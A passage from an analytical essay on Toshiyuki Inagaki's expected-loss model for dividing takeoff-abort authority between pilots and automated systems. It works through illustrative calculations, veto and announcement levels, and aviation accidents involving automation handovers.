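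Similar jams have happened before and since. At Munich in 1999, the crew of an aircraft of the same family rejected a takeoff after the aircraft had stood in gusts of up to 70 knots. A later overrun, covered in AIN's *MD-87 in Runway Excursion Accident Had Jammed Elevator* (2021), seriously injured two of the 23 people on board, and fire destroyed most of the aircraft. The first officer called the abort and closed the thrust levers, and the automatic brakes carried out that decision quickly and well by applying maximum braking.

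The Ypsilanti captain was right, but pilots who conclude that their aircraft cannot fly are often wrong. Among the late stops that van Es studied, mistaken decisions outnumbered correct ones, so an absolute Go rule would have been right slightly more often than the pilots were. But stopping by mistake is less dangerous than going by mistake, because an overrun is often survivable and an attempt to fly an unflyable aircraft may well not be.

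### What better sensors would fix

An advocate of full automation can answer much of this with better engineering. Suppose the computer stops the aircraft only when two detectors agree, and each is as good as the one in the first row of the earlier table. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alert on the same takeoff only once in ten billion takeoffs. They will agree on about 98 of the 100 real failures, and practically every alert the computer acts on will be true.

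The two detectors may not fail independently, because a bird strike, a bursting tyre or a fault in shared wiring can mislead both at once. If just one false alert in a hundred has such a common cause, the pair will give ten false alerts in 100 million takeoffs, and the chance that an alert is true will fall to 91%. That is still ten times the chance with one detector. Engineers could also make the software wait for a reading to persist, but during each half-second of waiting a heavy jet would use about 125 feet of runway and gain two knots, losing some of the time that automation was meant to save.

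Wrong takeoff data should be easier to deal with. At Melbourne the aircraft's computer held the correct weight and the laptop held the wrong one, so any program that compared them would have found a difference of 99 tonnes. Software is much better than a distracted crew at detecting such a mismatch. A second check could compare the acceleration during the roll with the acceleration the calculation assumed. Engineers had been studying automatic monitoring of takeoff performance since 1954, according to the ATSB, and accident investigators had been recommending its development since 1971. Some aircraft now make such checks. There is good reason to automate them whether the pilot or the computer makes the decision.

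Even the jammed elevator produced data that a computer could have used. At the last moment when braking would have kept the aircraft on the pavement, the left elevator had moved to about neutral while the right one was still about 16 degrees down. Software that compared the two might have raised an alert just in time, before the captain could feel that the nose was not rising. But someone would have had to foresee this failure and write the comparison, and Boeing had never before heard of the elevators jamming in winds below 65 knots. Engineers can write a rule for an unforeseen failure only after it has happened.

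Adding an exception for aircraft that cannot fly also brings back the problem of false alerts and makes it worse. Suppose, again only for illustration, that such a case arises once in 100 million takeoffs and that the detector gives a false alert once in 10 million. Ten of every eleven alerts will be false, as before. But a false alert after V1, which did no harm under the simple rule, would now make the computer stop a sound aircraft, and that stop may well end in an overrun.

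Certification is another difficulty. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA on flying with fewer pilots, points out that avionics safety assurance currently relies on handing authority from an automated function to a human when there is a safety concern. In cruise, a pilot can usually take over from an autopilot that disconnects. But if two engine sensors disagree one second before V1, a computer that hands back the decision gives the pilot the same ambiguous evidence and less time to act on it.

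## How can expected loss show who should decide?

On the takeoff roll, a pilot may act too late, and a computer may stop a sound aircraft because of a false alert. To compare these mistakes, Inagaki calculates a conditional expected loss for each way of deciding. It is conditional because it covers only takeoffs in which an alert sounds. The calculation multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. For example, a mistake that causes a loss of 500 units and follows one alert in a hundred adds 5 units to the total.

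### From plant alarms to takeoffs

Inagaki came to the problem from reliability engineering. His 1997 article for Japanese engineers explained that the classical theory of the 1960s and early 1970s assumed that a system fails when enough of its parts have failed. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had recognised that a system can also fail partly because one of its components is working. For example, if a broken sensor reports a fault in a healthy plant, a working computer shuts the plant down, while a broken computer would have left it running. Inagaki wrote that systems a computer controls from sensor readings can fail in this way.

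Inagaki (1993), in *Situation-adaptive degree of automation for system safety*, studied who should respond to an emergency in a large, complex system such as an industrial plant. His probability analysis allowed for operators who distrust the alarm or misunderstand the situation, and for a process that keeps changing while they think. He concluded that the degree of automation should vary with the situation, and he gave criteria for setting it. Following those criteria could break the rule, if read literally, that a human must always be in control. He argued that human-centred automation nevertheless required a degree of automation that could change.

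By 1997 Inagaki had turned to takeoffs. The accident at Fukuoka the year before raised the question of what anyone can reasonably demand of a pilot in an emergency. He wrote in the Japanese article that a few seconds is about enough for a practised, almost automatic movement, but that a pilot facing an alert has to apply rules or reason from knowledge. People discussing whether to automate the decision tended to argue for full automation or for leaving everything to the pilot. Inagaki thought it unrealistic to assume that sensors and computers never fail, and too harsh to expect pilots to make the right decision instantly every time. He wanted a mathematical model that included the reliability of the equipment, the aircraft's speed, the time available, the pilot's errors and hesitation, and the risks of a wrong decision.

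A takeoff makes the mathematics harder, because the correct response to the same alert reverses at V1.

Inagaki published the takeoff model in two papers in 1997, one of them with his colleague Makoto Itoh. He set out its assumptions and results in a short paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), the proceedings of a March 1998 conference. In the abstract of a 2000 journal article, he uses the word "proves" twice, once for the claim that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot, and once for a claim about cockpit warnings.

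### The model in Inagaki's terms

The conference paper lists five assumptions. An engine failure alert can be wrong. The pilot always takes some time to respond. The pilot may mistake a true alert for a false one, or a false alert for a true one, or may hesitate and not decide which it is. Wrong or late decisions and actions cause losses, and these losses vary with the situation.

A pilot who cannot judge whether the alert is correct must still act, and can follow one of two policies. Under the trustful policy (TP), the pilot assumes that the engine has failed. Under the distrustful policy (DP), the pilot assumes that it is working. Inagaki compares these policies with an automated system (AS) that makes the decision itself, and writes the three conditional expected losses as LTP, LDP and LAS. The policies matter only when the pilot hesitates, because a pilot who has judged the alert, rightly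 or wrongly, acts on that judgement.

He then divides the takeoff roll into phases according to when the alert sounds and who can still begin to stop the aircraft by V1.

| Phase | When the alert sounds | Order of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far below V1 | LDP < LTP ≤ LAS |
| 2 | Below V1 but near it | LDP < LTP; LAS may be higher or lower than either |
| 3a | Almost at V1; the computer can begin to stop in time, but no pilot can | LDP < LTP; LAS may be higher or lower than either |
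| 3b | Almost at V1; neither can begin to stop in time | LAS < LDP < LTP |

The conference paper gives these results without derivations or cost figures, and refers to the two 1997 papers for the proof.

Inagaki's main conclusion, that neither full automation nor leaving every decision to the pilot is always best, follows from the top and bottom rows alone. In Phase 1, a pilot does at least as well as the computer. In Phase 3b, the computer does better than a pilot under either policy. In Phases 2 and 3a, the better decision-maker depends on the particular probabilities and losses.

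In Phase 3b, it is too late to stop, so the computer continues the takeoff. Inagaki explains that a pilot does worse here because the engine failed before V1, and the pilot may not realise that the chance to stop has gone. Continuing is correct whether the alert is true or false, so even if the pilot knows something about the engine that the computer does not, that knowledge can no longer improve the decision.

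The only result that favours the computer outright applies when the computer keeps the thrust on. No general result shows that a computer should brake an aircraft on its own. Inagaki's broader 2003 rule, which gives the computer authority when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate, therefore follows from these orderings in Phase 3b but not in Phase 3a.

### A worked example near V1

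A much simpler model than Inagaki's illustrates how letting the computer brake can give a lower expected loss than leaving the decision to the pilot. The aircraft is just below V1, and the computer can still begin to stop in time. The computer stops on every alert, and each stop incurs a loss of a. The alert is true with probability p. The pilot misjudges it with probability m, hesitates with probability h, and otherwise judges it correctly and acts in time.

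Continuing with a failed engine costs g, a late stop costs d, and continuing after a false alert costs nothing. A pilot who hesitates ends up stopping late. The pilot's expected loss is then

p[(1 − m − h)a + mg + hd] + (1 − p)[ma + hd]

and the computer's is a.

The first bracket covers true alerts, where the pilot stops promptly, wrongly continues or stops late. The second bracket covers false alerts, where the pilot may wrongly stop or stop late after hesitating. It has no term for correctly ignoring the alert, because that adds no loss.

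Suppose p = 0.9, m = 0.05, h = 0.15, a = 5, g = 50 and d = 500. The costs have no natural unit, and only their ratios affect the comparison. In 1,000 alerts, the pilot's results would be as follows.

| Alert | What the pilot does | Cases | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Stops promptly | 720 | 5 | 3,600 |
| True | Wrongly continues | 45 | 50 | 2,250 |
| True | Hesitates and stops late | 135 | 500 | 67,500 |
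| False | Correctly continues | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Wrongly stops | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| False | Hesitates and stops late | 15 | 500 | 7,500 |

The pilot's loss totals 80,875, or about 80.9 per alert, and hesitation accounts for 93% of it. The computer stops 1,000 times, for a total loss of 5,000, or 5 per alert.

The pilot does better than the computer only in the 80 cases where the pilot correctly continues after a false alert. In each case, the pilot avoids the loss of 5 units from the computer's unnecessary stop, for a total of 400. To do this, the pilot needs evidence that the alert lacks, such as the feel of the aircraft. Without it, the pilot couldn't tell one alert from another and could do no better than respond to them all in the same way, which a computer could do sooner.

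Better judgement can't reduce the loss much in this example, because only 100 in 1,000 alerts are false and stopping for one does little harm. Even a perfect pilot would lose only half a unit less per alert than the computer. Better judgement helps more when more alerts are false. The detector described earlier is right only 9% of the time. With that detector, a pilot who never hesitated but misjudged 5% of alerts would lose about 0.9 units per alert, while a computer that stopped every time would still lose 5.

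### How much depends on the numbers

The example makes the pilot look especially bad because hesitation always ends in a late stop, which is the trustful policy. Under the distrustful policy, a pilot who hesitates continues the takeoff. Hesitation then costs g if the alert is true and nothing if it is false, and the expected loss becomes

p[(1 − m − h)a + (m + h)g] + (1 − p)ma

which is about 12.6. The pilot still does worse than the computer, but the change of policy has closed 90% of the gap. Inagaki calls the distrustful policy "Go-Mindedness" and finds that it makes takeoffs safer in Phases 2 and 3a, even when the situation is very uncertain. Crews can adopt it without any new equipment, as in the FAA guide's sample briefing.

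The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Pilot who stops if unsure | Pilot who continues if unsure | Computer that always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 12.6 | 5 |
| A late stop costs 50 instead of 500 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 5 |
| Continuing with a failed engine costs 5 instead of 50 | 78.9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| The pilot hesitates over 1% of alerts instead of 15% | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5 |
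| The pilot never misjudges or hesitates | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The pilot's expected loss depends heavily on the loss assigned to a late stop. But the computer still has the lower expected loss when that figure is cut to a tenth, as might be fair when the runway has plenty of length to spare. The same is true when hesitation is reduced to 1%, because the pilot still misjudges 5% of alerts and each failed engine wrongly judged to be working carries a loss of 50.

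The loss from continuing with a failed engine matters more. If it is below about 7.6 units, roughly one and a half times the loss from a prompt stop, a pilot who continues when unsure does better than the computer. The example sets this loss at ten times that of a prompt stop, which looks too high for a failure just before V1. An airliner whose engine fails there should still be able to take off, and the accident records contain almost no cases where one could not. A prompt stop from nearly the same speed also carries some risk.

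If continuing and stopping promptly each carry a loss of 5 units, a computer that always continues has an expected loss of 4.5 units per alert, less than one that always stops. The argument for a computer that brakes is therefore weaker close to V1 than the original figures suggest.

The arithmetic also raises a doubt about one of Inagaki's rankings. In the example, a hesitating pilot loses d by stopping late and an average of pg by continuing. Continuing is therefore better whenever pg is less than d, as it is near V1, where pg is 45 and d is 500. Far below V1, a late stop should lose little because most of the runway is still ahead, while continuing should be dangerous because the aircraft must still do most of its accelerating on reduced thrust. The trustful policy should therefore do better there, but Inagaki ranks the distrustful policy ahead in Phase 1. His model may define the losses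 or the pilot's later options differently, but the conference paper gives no figures that would explain the result.

### What "proved" means

Inagaki proved that the orderings follow from the model, but testing whether the model describes airline pilots and real engine alerts requires measurements. In the 1997 Japanese article, he warned that a collection of mathematical models of the components may not capture how people and machines affect one another, including how distrust and excessive trust can coexist, and he asked for psychological experiments as well. He ended the conference paper by calling for more research to validate the idea, since its value may depend on the task.

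Nobody has good estimates of the error rates, and accident files aren't enough to estimate them. The 15% figure for hesitation is close to the share of very slow reactions in the Qantas simulator tests, but pilots may react slowly for reasons other than being unsure whether an alert is true.

The example also uses the same error rates for every alert. A pilot will probably hesitate more over a false alert, when the engine feels normal and the display contradicts it, than over a true one accompanied by a bang and a swing. Frequent false alerts may also make pilots slower to believe true ones. Inagaki included distrust of the alarm in his 1993 analysis for a similar reason. If p and h depend on each other, improving the detector would reduce hesitation as well as unnecessary stops, and a calculation with h fixed at 15% would underestimate the benefit.

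Assigning the losses also requires a difficult judgement. To say that a late stop is 100 times as bad as a prompt one, someone has to weigh deaths and injuries against hot brakes, delays and missed connections. Expected loss also treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a frequent minor loss with the same average. Regulators may not accept that, especially if the new system could cause a new kind of accident.

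The calculation is also limited by its list of possible situations. In the example, the engine has either failed or not, and continuing after a false alert causes no loss. But an alert can be wrong about the engine when something else is wrong with the aircraft, as when a burst tyre damages the wiring. Inagaki (2002), in *Challenge toward ultimate safety*, conceded that designers cannot list every situation that might arise in a changing environment, and that the pilot must therefore make some decisions on the spot. He was discussing systems that warn of terrain and other aircraft, but the point applies equally to a computer that decides whether to stop a takeoff.

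### A computer that does more than obey the alert

The computer in the example is unrealistically simple. It stops on every alert, though a real one could be more selective, and the assumption that it always succeeds is too optimistic.

A better computer would check the alert against other readings. Suppose it correctly dismissed 90% of false alerts and wrongly dismissed 1% of true ones. With p = 0.9, its expected loss would be

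0.9(0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50) + 0.1(0.1 × 5) ≈ 4.96

which is hardly an improvement on 5, because so few alerts are false. When only 9% of alerts are true, the same checks would reduce its loss from 5 to about 0.95, close to the 0.9 of the pilot who never hesitates. The pilot's advantage comes from having additional evidence, so the computer can take much of it away if engineers give it comparable evidence.

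But a computer can also fail to act. If it did nothing after one alert in 1,000, and the pilots noticed only in time for a late stop, its expected loss would rise by about half a unit, which is the most a perfect pilot could save by recognising false alerts when p = 0.9. Inagaki's five assumptions don't include an error rate for the computer, although he discusses computer failure elsewhere as a reason not to automate fully.

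He treated the machine's mistakes more fully in a later model of driving. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, considered a car whose computer monitors the traffic and the driver. If the vehicle in front brakes sharply and the driver does nothing, the computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. To help, it must correctly judge both that the situation is unsafe and that the driver has not reacted. If these judgements fail independently, the chance that automatic braking prevents the accident is

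P(judges unsafe | unsafe) × P(judges no action | no action)

The calculation for a warning also multiplies by the chance that the driver responds, so automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure. For example, if each judgement is right 99% of the time and drivers respond to 80% of warnings, automatic braking prevents 98% of the accidents and warnings prevent 78%.

Inagaki and Sheridan also calculated how often the computer would intervene when the situation was safe. The probability of this mistake is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but unnecessary braking may get the car hit from behind, while an unnecessary warning mainly makes the driver distrust the system. Waiting longer before judging the situation would reduce these mistakes. Automatic braking can wait somewhat longer, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

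Conditional expected loss counts only takeoffs with an alert, so a similar model of takeoff would also need to include unwanted braking when there has been no alert. The best detector in the earlier table would give 109 alerts between 120 knots and V1 in 100 million takeoffs, and about 91% of them would be true. Compared with a pilot who continues when unsure, the computer in the original example reduces expected loss by about 7.6 units per alert, or roughly 830 units in total. If it braked for no reason just after V1 on two other takeoffs, at 500 units each, it would cancel the entire reduction. The machinery that enforces the computer's decision would therefore have to be extraordinarily reliable on takeoffs without an alert.

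### The missing cost of the handover

Inagaki argues for trading authority so that the better decision-maker decides in each phase. If switching between pilot and computer adds no loss, this arrangement must have a lower expected loss than always leaving the decision to the pilot or always leaving it to the computer. But the five assumptions don't account for a handover that goes wrong, where the pilot may not know who has authority or may act against the computer.

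How reliable would the handover have to be? Suppose a failed one leads to a late stop costing 500, and all other cases cost 5, as in the original example. If handovers fail with probability k, the expected loss is

5(1 − k) + 500k = 5 + 495k

Trading authority has a lower expected loss than leaving the decision to a pilot who stops late when unsure, as long as fewer than about 15% of handovers fail. If the pilot instead continues when unsure, the limit is about 1.5%. If the loss assigned to continuing with a failed engine is only 5, the pilot who continues when unsure has a lower expected loss than the computer even when every handover works.

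An accident that Inagaki described in 1997 shows how such a failure can develop. On 30 June 1994, an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse on a test flight that was to include a simulated engine failure. The crew had set the autopilot to level off at 2,000 feet, and they engaged it six seconds after takeoff. Two seconds later, the autopilot automatically began to level off, using climb rates calculated for a lightly loaded aircraft with both engines running.

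The captain did not notice the change and reduced the left engine to idle. The aircraft could now climb at only about 2,000 feet per minute instead of 6,000, but the autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the planned rates. Sixteen seconds after takeoff, with the nose nearly 30 degrees up, the captain asked what was happening. He took over manually, but the unequal thrust had rolled the aircraft steeply to the left, and he could not recover.

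No engine had failed and the autopilot was following its programming. The captain had the authority to take over, but he didn't understand what the automation was doing until too late. In a 2018 column on the danger of such transfers, Inagaki wrote that when a machine decides to hand control to a human, the handover does not always succeed.

Switching authority back and forth adds another difficulty. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), cited in Inagaki's 2003 chapter, alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. A takeoff roll would need only one or two changes of authority, but they would come within seconds of each other, when the crew had the least attention to spare.

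The pilot and the computer may also act against each other. In explaining why the computer never rejects a takeoff in Phase 3b, Inagaki remarks that no pilot would accept automation that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to continue. The same conflict could arise in Phase 3a if the computer has authority there and brakes in response to an alert that the pilot believes is false, while the pilot is trying to take off. If Inagaki is right about what pilots would accept, his remark counts against computer braking in Phase 3a too, even when braking has the lower expected loss.

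Inagaki, Itoh and the psychologist Neville Moray built a simulated heating plant that provides some evidence on how people work with such an arrangement. Inagaki reports in Scerbo and Mouloua that 30 computer science students controlled the temperature of an apartment complex and dealt with faults in the pipes. A leak required a repair crew, while a complete break required shutting the plant down. The computer sometimes mixed up the two, and its warnings were correct in 100%, 90% or 70% of cases, depending on the group. Each student worked both in a manual mode, in which the computer could only warn and advise, and in a mode that let it send the crew or shut down the plant without an order.

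The students had far more accidents in the manual mode. When faults were severe, less water was lost if the computer acted, whether or not its warnings were reliable. When faults were small, people did better, especially if the warnings were reliable. Inagaki also concluded from the results that humans should remain in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. These findings match the takeoff example, where the computer's advantage is acting promptly and the human's is recognising a false alert.

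Unlike the takeoff calculation, the experiment included people and a computer that could act without being asked. But the students were not trained operators, and a heating plant has no equivalent of V1, where the correct response to an alert reverses within a second. The experiment also persuaded Inagaki that the ten-point scale needed a step between levels 6 and 7. At this "level 6.5", the computer announces to the human what it is about to do and then does it, without allowing a veto. He hoped the announcement would make the computer's action less surprising when there was no time to ask for consent.

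## How should authority move with speed and uncertainty?

Inagaki drew three rules from his model. The pilot must have authority when the speed is far below V1. The computer must have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

Designers of such a system have to turn "far below", "almost" and "may hesitate" into quantities a computer can measure during a takeoff roll.

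### The same formula at three speeds

The simplified model of expected loss shows why the answer changes with speed. As before, a is the loss from a prompt stop, g is the loss from continuing with a failed engine, and d is the loss from a late stop. An alert is true with probability p. With probability h, the pilot hesitates and then stops late. The pilot misjudges 5% of alerts throughout, and the computer stops on every alert.

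| Speed | a, g, d | p | h | Pilot's loss | Computer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 15% | 0.92 | 1 |
| Middle | 2, 20, 20 | 0.9 | 15% | 5.35 | 2 |
| Middle | 2, 20, 20 | 0.5 | 1% | 1.69 | 2 |
| Near V1 | 5, 50, 500 | 0.9 | 15% | 80.9 | 5 |
| Near V1 | 5, 50, 500 | 0.5 | 1% | 8.7 | 5 |
| Near V1 | 5, 50, 500 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 5.0 | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, and a different choice would move the boundaries.

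At low speed, every mistake is as bad as a prompt stop. A pilot who wrongly dismisses an alert at 60 knots can still notice the missing thrust a few seconds later and stop with most of the runway ahead. The only way to do better than a prompt stop is to recognise a false alert, which the pilot sometimes does and the computer never does. This gives the pilot a small advantage, but with p = 0.9 and h = 15%, it disappears if wrongly continuing is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a prompt stop.

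The low-speed figures also help explain the ranking that looked odd earlier, in which a pilot far below V1 does better by distrusting a doubtful alert. A hesitating pilot loses 1 unit by stopping but only 0.9 on average by continuing, because one alert in ten is false. The expected losses are then 0.905 for the distrustful pilot, 0.92 for the trustful pilot and 1 for the computer, which matches Inagaki's ranking. This ranking depends on the pilot being able to recover from a wrong decision to continue.

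At middle speed, either the pilot or the computer can do better. The pilot does better in the third row of the table only because alerts are less reliable and hesitation is also rarer. The pilot loses 2.80 if only the hesitation rate falls to 1%, and 4.35 if only the alerts become less reliable. A pilot who never hesitates does better than the computer as long as no more than 68% of alerts are true. At a hesitation rate of 5%, that limit drops to 33%. At hesitation rates above 9.5%, the computer does better however unreliable the alerts are.

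Near V1, with p = 0.5, the pilot does better than the computer only if the pilot hesitates on fewer than about one alert in 400 (h = 0.25%). With p = 0.9, the computer does better even if the pilot never hesitates. These results depend mostly on the very large loss assigned to a late stop. If the pilot continues when unsure, the break-even hesitation rate at p = 0.5 rises to about 5.6%, so a crew that has agreed to continue in doubtful cases needs the computer much less.

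Uncertainty can therefore favour either the pilot or the computer. When an alert is doubtful, the pilot's ability to recognise a false one is more valuable, but the pilot is also most likely to hesitate. A rule that gave the pilot every ambiguous alert would be wrong whenever the harm from hesitation outweighed the benefit of recognising false alerts.

### What should trigger the transfer?

The pilot could ask the computer to take over, or the computer could take over unasked. Experiments that Inagaki reviews give some support to each. Hancock and colleagues found in 1991 that people managing several tasks did better on one task when they could choose when to automate another. But Harris and colleagues found in 1994 that this freedom helped less than automatic transfer when the workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In a 1993 study, tired participants were less likely to switch on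 the automation even when they were supposed to use it. An engine failure near V1 changes the workload about as abruptly as anything can, so if the computer has to wait for the pilot's request, it will probably take over too late.

Automatic transfers of authority can depend on an event, on measurements of the person, or on a model that predicts how the person is coping. Event triggers are the easiest to build, but an event is weak evidence of how a particular person is coping. Measurements can be tailored to the individual, but they usually detect trouble after it has begun. A model might give earlier warning if it were accurate enough.

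*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) puts the takeoff decision in the event-based group, along with a combat aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground. That system first only warns the pilot (level 4), then pulls up if the pilot does not respond (level 6).

The event that transfers authority during takeoff has to combine an engine alert with the time left before V1. Suppose V1 is 148 knots, a pilot needs three seconds to begin stopping, and a computer needs a tenth of a second.

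| Acceleration | Latest alert speed for the pilot to begin stopping by V1 | Latest alert speed for the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 knots per second | 139 knots | 147.7 knots |
| 4 knots per second | 136 knots | 147.6 knots |
| 6 knots per second | 130 knots | 147.4 knots |

A boundary fixed at 136 knots would therefore be too late for an aircraft that accelerates quickly and too early for one that accelerates slowly. A boundary set three seconds before V1 would suit both, and the computer could calculate it from speed and acceleration. It would still depend on the reaction time the designer assumed. If the pilot needs only one second to react and the aircraft gains 4 knots per second, the boundary moves from 136 to 144 knots.

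An engine failure reduces the acceleration, so the aircraft reaches V1 a little later than the computer predicted just before the alert. If the alert is false, the acceleration does not change. Measuring acceleration therefore helps the computer estimate the time left before V1 and judge whether the alert is real, although the computer needs a moment to distinguish a real drop from the effect of a gust or a bump in the runway.

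In the gap between the two cut-offs, the pilot can no longer begin a stop in time and should continue. Stopping by computer has a loss of a, while continuing has an average loss of pg, so the computer should brake only if pg is greater than a. With a = 5 and p = 0.9, g must be more than about 5.6. How well the pilot diagnoses the engine no longer matters, because the pilot should continue whatever the diagnosis.

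In a lecture on transport safety, *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) describes the outcome he has in mind when a crew wrongly continues a takeoff. The aircraft dumps fuel until it is light enough to land, then makes an emergency landing. This is expensive and unpleasant but far less serious than a crash. If the loss from wrongly continuing is less than about 1.1 times the loss from a prompt stop at high speed, a computer that brakes in this gap does more harm than good.

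### Could a computer detect hesitation within a second?

A pilot's hesitation is a mental state, so a computer can only infer it. The automatic braking system that Inagaki and Sheridan analysed detects a missing action, the driver's failure to brake. It doesn't need to determine whether the driver is distracted, confused or asleep, because the car must slow down in each case.

The same method works poorly on a runway because a pilot who has correctly judged an alert to be false and a pilot who is still undecided both leave the thrust levers alone. In the second row of the loss table, 275 pilots in every 1,000 would still have the thrust on after the others had begun to stop. Of these, 150 would be hesitating and 125 would have decided to continue, 80 of them correctly. In the third row, 505 would have the thrust on and only 10 of them would be hesitating.

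In the third row, a computer that braked whenever the pilot did nothing would overrule 470 correct decisions to help 10 hesitating pilots and correct 25 wrong decisions. The pilots' inaction is evidence that an alert is false, because half of all alerts in that row are true, but only 6% of those that the pilots do not act on. A computer that took this into account would usually leave the thrust on too.

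If the computer waits one second to see what the pilot does, a heavy jet accelerating at 4 knots per second near V1 uses about 250 feet of runway. With that wait, the alert must sound at least 1.1 seconds before V1 for the computer to begin stopping in time. One second is also too short to distinguish slow pilots from undecided ones. In the Qantas simulator tests, about a third of pilots took more than two seconds to react after someone had called out the failure.

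Physical measurements would be faster only if they carried enough information. Inagaki mentions using pupil size and heart rate to monitor a person's workload. But at 90 beats a minute, a heart beats only once or twice in a second, and a pilot's pulse may be high during any takeoff. The movement of the thrust levers is more direct. At Columbia the captain reduced power, increased it and reduced it again. A computer could have recognised this as indecision, but the pattern took more than two seconds to appear.

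The pilot could instead report the decision, perhaps by pressing a button on the thrust levers to confirm a choice to continue. If the pilot didn't press it, the computer would treat that as hesitation. This would remove most of the ambiguity, but it would add a task at the busiest moment of the takeoff. A pilot who judged the alert correctly but forgot the button would lose the decision to the computer.

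Inagaki's rule requires only that the pilot *may* hesitate. This suggests that designers can measure how often crews hesitate at each speed and use that rate to decide in advance who should have authority, which is simpler than having the computer detect a particular pilot's hesitation. In a takeoff simulator that Inagaki describes, the computer could take over to continue the takeoff when it determined that a human could no longer begin to stop before V1, without trying to infer what the participants were thinking. No takeoff in this mode ended in an overrun, while some did when the participants had full authority.

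### Is there time for a veto?

Once the computer has authority, it can give the pilot time to veto an action (level 6), announce the action and then carry it out (level 6.5), or act and report afterwards (level 7). Inagaki, Itoh and Moray added level 6.5 for emergencies that leave no time for a veto.

A veto seems to combine the computer's speed with the pilot's judgement. If the pilot hesitates, the computer stops the aircraft promptly. If the pilot recognises a false alert, the takeoff continues. Suppose the veto takes no time at all. The pilot will still wrongly veto 5% of true alerts, so the expected loss is

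p[(1 − m)a + mg] + (1 − p)(m + h)a

where m is the 5% chance of a misjudgement.

| Speed | p | h | Pilot decides | Computer, no veto | Computer, instant veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.9 | 15% | 5.35 | 2 | 2.65 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 1% | 1.69 | 2 | 1.51 |
| Near V1 | 0.9 | 15% | 80.9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Near V1 | 0.5 | 1% | 8.7 | 5 | 3.8 |

A pilot veto makes the result slightly worse when most alerts are true, because the harm from wrongly rejecting a few true alerts outweighs the benefit of preventing unnecessary stops. When half the alerts are false, the veto does better than either the pilot or the computer alone, even near V1.

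But a veto is only useful if pilots have time to use it. In a 2018 column in Japanese, Inagaki gives the example of the Airbus A350, which starts a countdown of about ten seconds when the cabin suddenly loses pressure. If the pilots neither cancel the alert nor take manual control, the aircraft moves sideways off its route to avoid traffic below and begins an emergency descent. During a takeoff roll, an aircraft gaining 4 knots per second would be 40 knots faster by the end of a ten-second countdown.

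Even a one-second veto window can be too long. If the alert sounds less than a second before V1, every stop that the pilot does not veto begins after V1. In the last row of the table, that would raise the expected loss from 3.8 to about 254. A veto could work at middle speeds, where there are a few seconds to spare, but near V1 the computer has to brake at once or leave the thrust on.

Inagaki similarly argues that level 6 is unsuitable if a delay of two or three seconds after the alert would make recovery impossible. If designers cannot guarantee that a person will do what is needed within about a second, he thinks the computer should be ready to act without delay. A Japanese train protection system already works at level 6.5. When a train seems likely to run past a stop signal, the system sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brakes at the same time.

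At level 7, the computer acts first and explains afterwards. Some cars, for example, brake automatically to avoid a collision and display a message only after stopping. The driver feels the braking immediately and can usually see the reason for it. But a pilot who felt an unexplained deceleration at 140 knots might take it for a second failure and push the thrust levers forward. An announcement that starts at the same time as the braking would not delay it, so there is little reason to prefer level 7 for a rejected takeoff.

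The announcement can prevent confusion, but it can't resolve a disagreement between the pilot and the computer. When an Airbus A300 approached Nagoya in 1994, the pilot accidentally commanded the automation to abandon the landing. Inagaki recounts that the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not cancel it correctly. He pushed the nose down to land while the automation raised it to climb away, each countering the other with more control, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. A crew that hears "rejecting takeoff" and believes the alert is false could end up fighting the automation in the same way. At level 6.5, the designer therefore also has to decide what happens if the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward.

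Evidence on the levels comes mainly from simulations of tasks other than takeoff. Inagaki reports a computer model of drivers who relied on automatic cruise control and were slow to notice when the car ahead braked hard. They had significantly more accidents at level 4, where the car only gave a warning, than at level 6 or 6.5, where it could brake. The result supports automatic action when people are inattentive, but it does not show that 6.5 is better than 6. Another simulation, of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, compared levels 5, 6 and 7. According to Inagaki, level 6 gave the shortest average completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The best level therefore depends partly on what the designer wants to improve.

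### A fixed boundary or an adaptive one?

Crews already use fixed speed boundaries, one at 80 or 100 knots and another at V1. Code7700 quotes industry takeoff training material about a large US airline that requires crews to finish saying "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed. This should prevent a captain from accidentally deciding to stop during the call, when the aircraft has already passed V1.

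A fixed boundary for the computer could work the same way. The crew would practise using it in a simulator, discuss it before takeoff and hear a call when the aircraft reached it. Everyone would know who had authority at each speed. But a fixed boundary wouldn't account for how reliable a particular alert was, so the decision would sometimes fall to the pilot when the computer was more likely to make it well, or the reverse.

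An adaptive boundary would fit the expected-loss model better. The computer might take authority several seconds before V1 if two engine sensors agreed, but leave the decision to the pilot for longer if they disagreed. The crew would then know who had authority only if they knew whether the sensors agreed. Inagaki warns that with this kind of rule, when two conditions differ only slightly, an operator may think that one has been met while the computer has detected the other, and the automation then does something unexpected.

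The model gives a rough estimate of how much an adaptive rule would help. Suppose three-quarters of middle-speed alerts resemble the second row of the first table and the rest resemble the third. The average loss is 4.4 if the pilot always decides and 2 if the computer always decides. A perfect adaptive rule, which always picks the better decision-maker, lowers the loss only from 2 to about 1.92.

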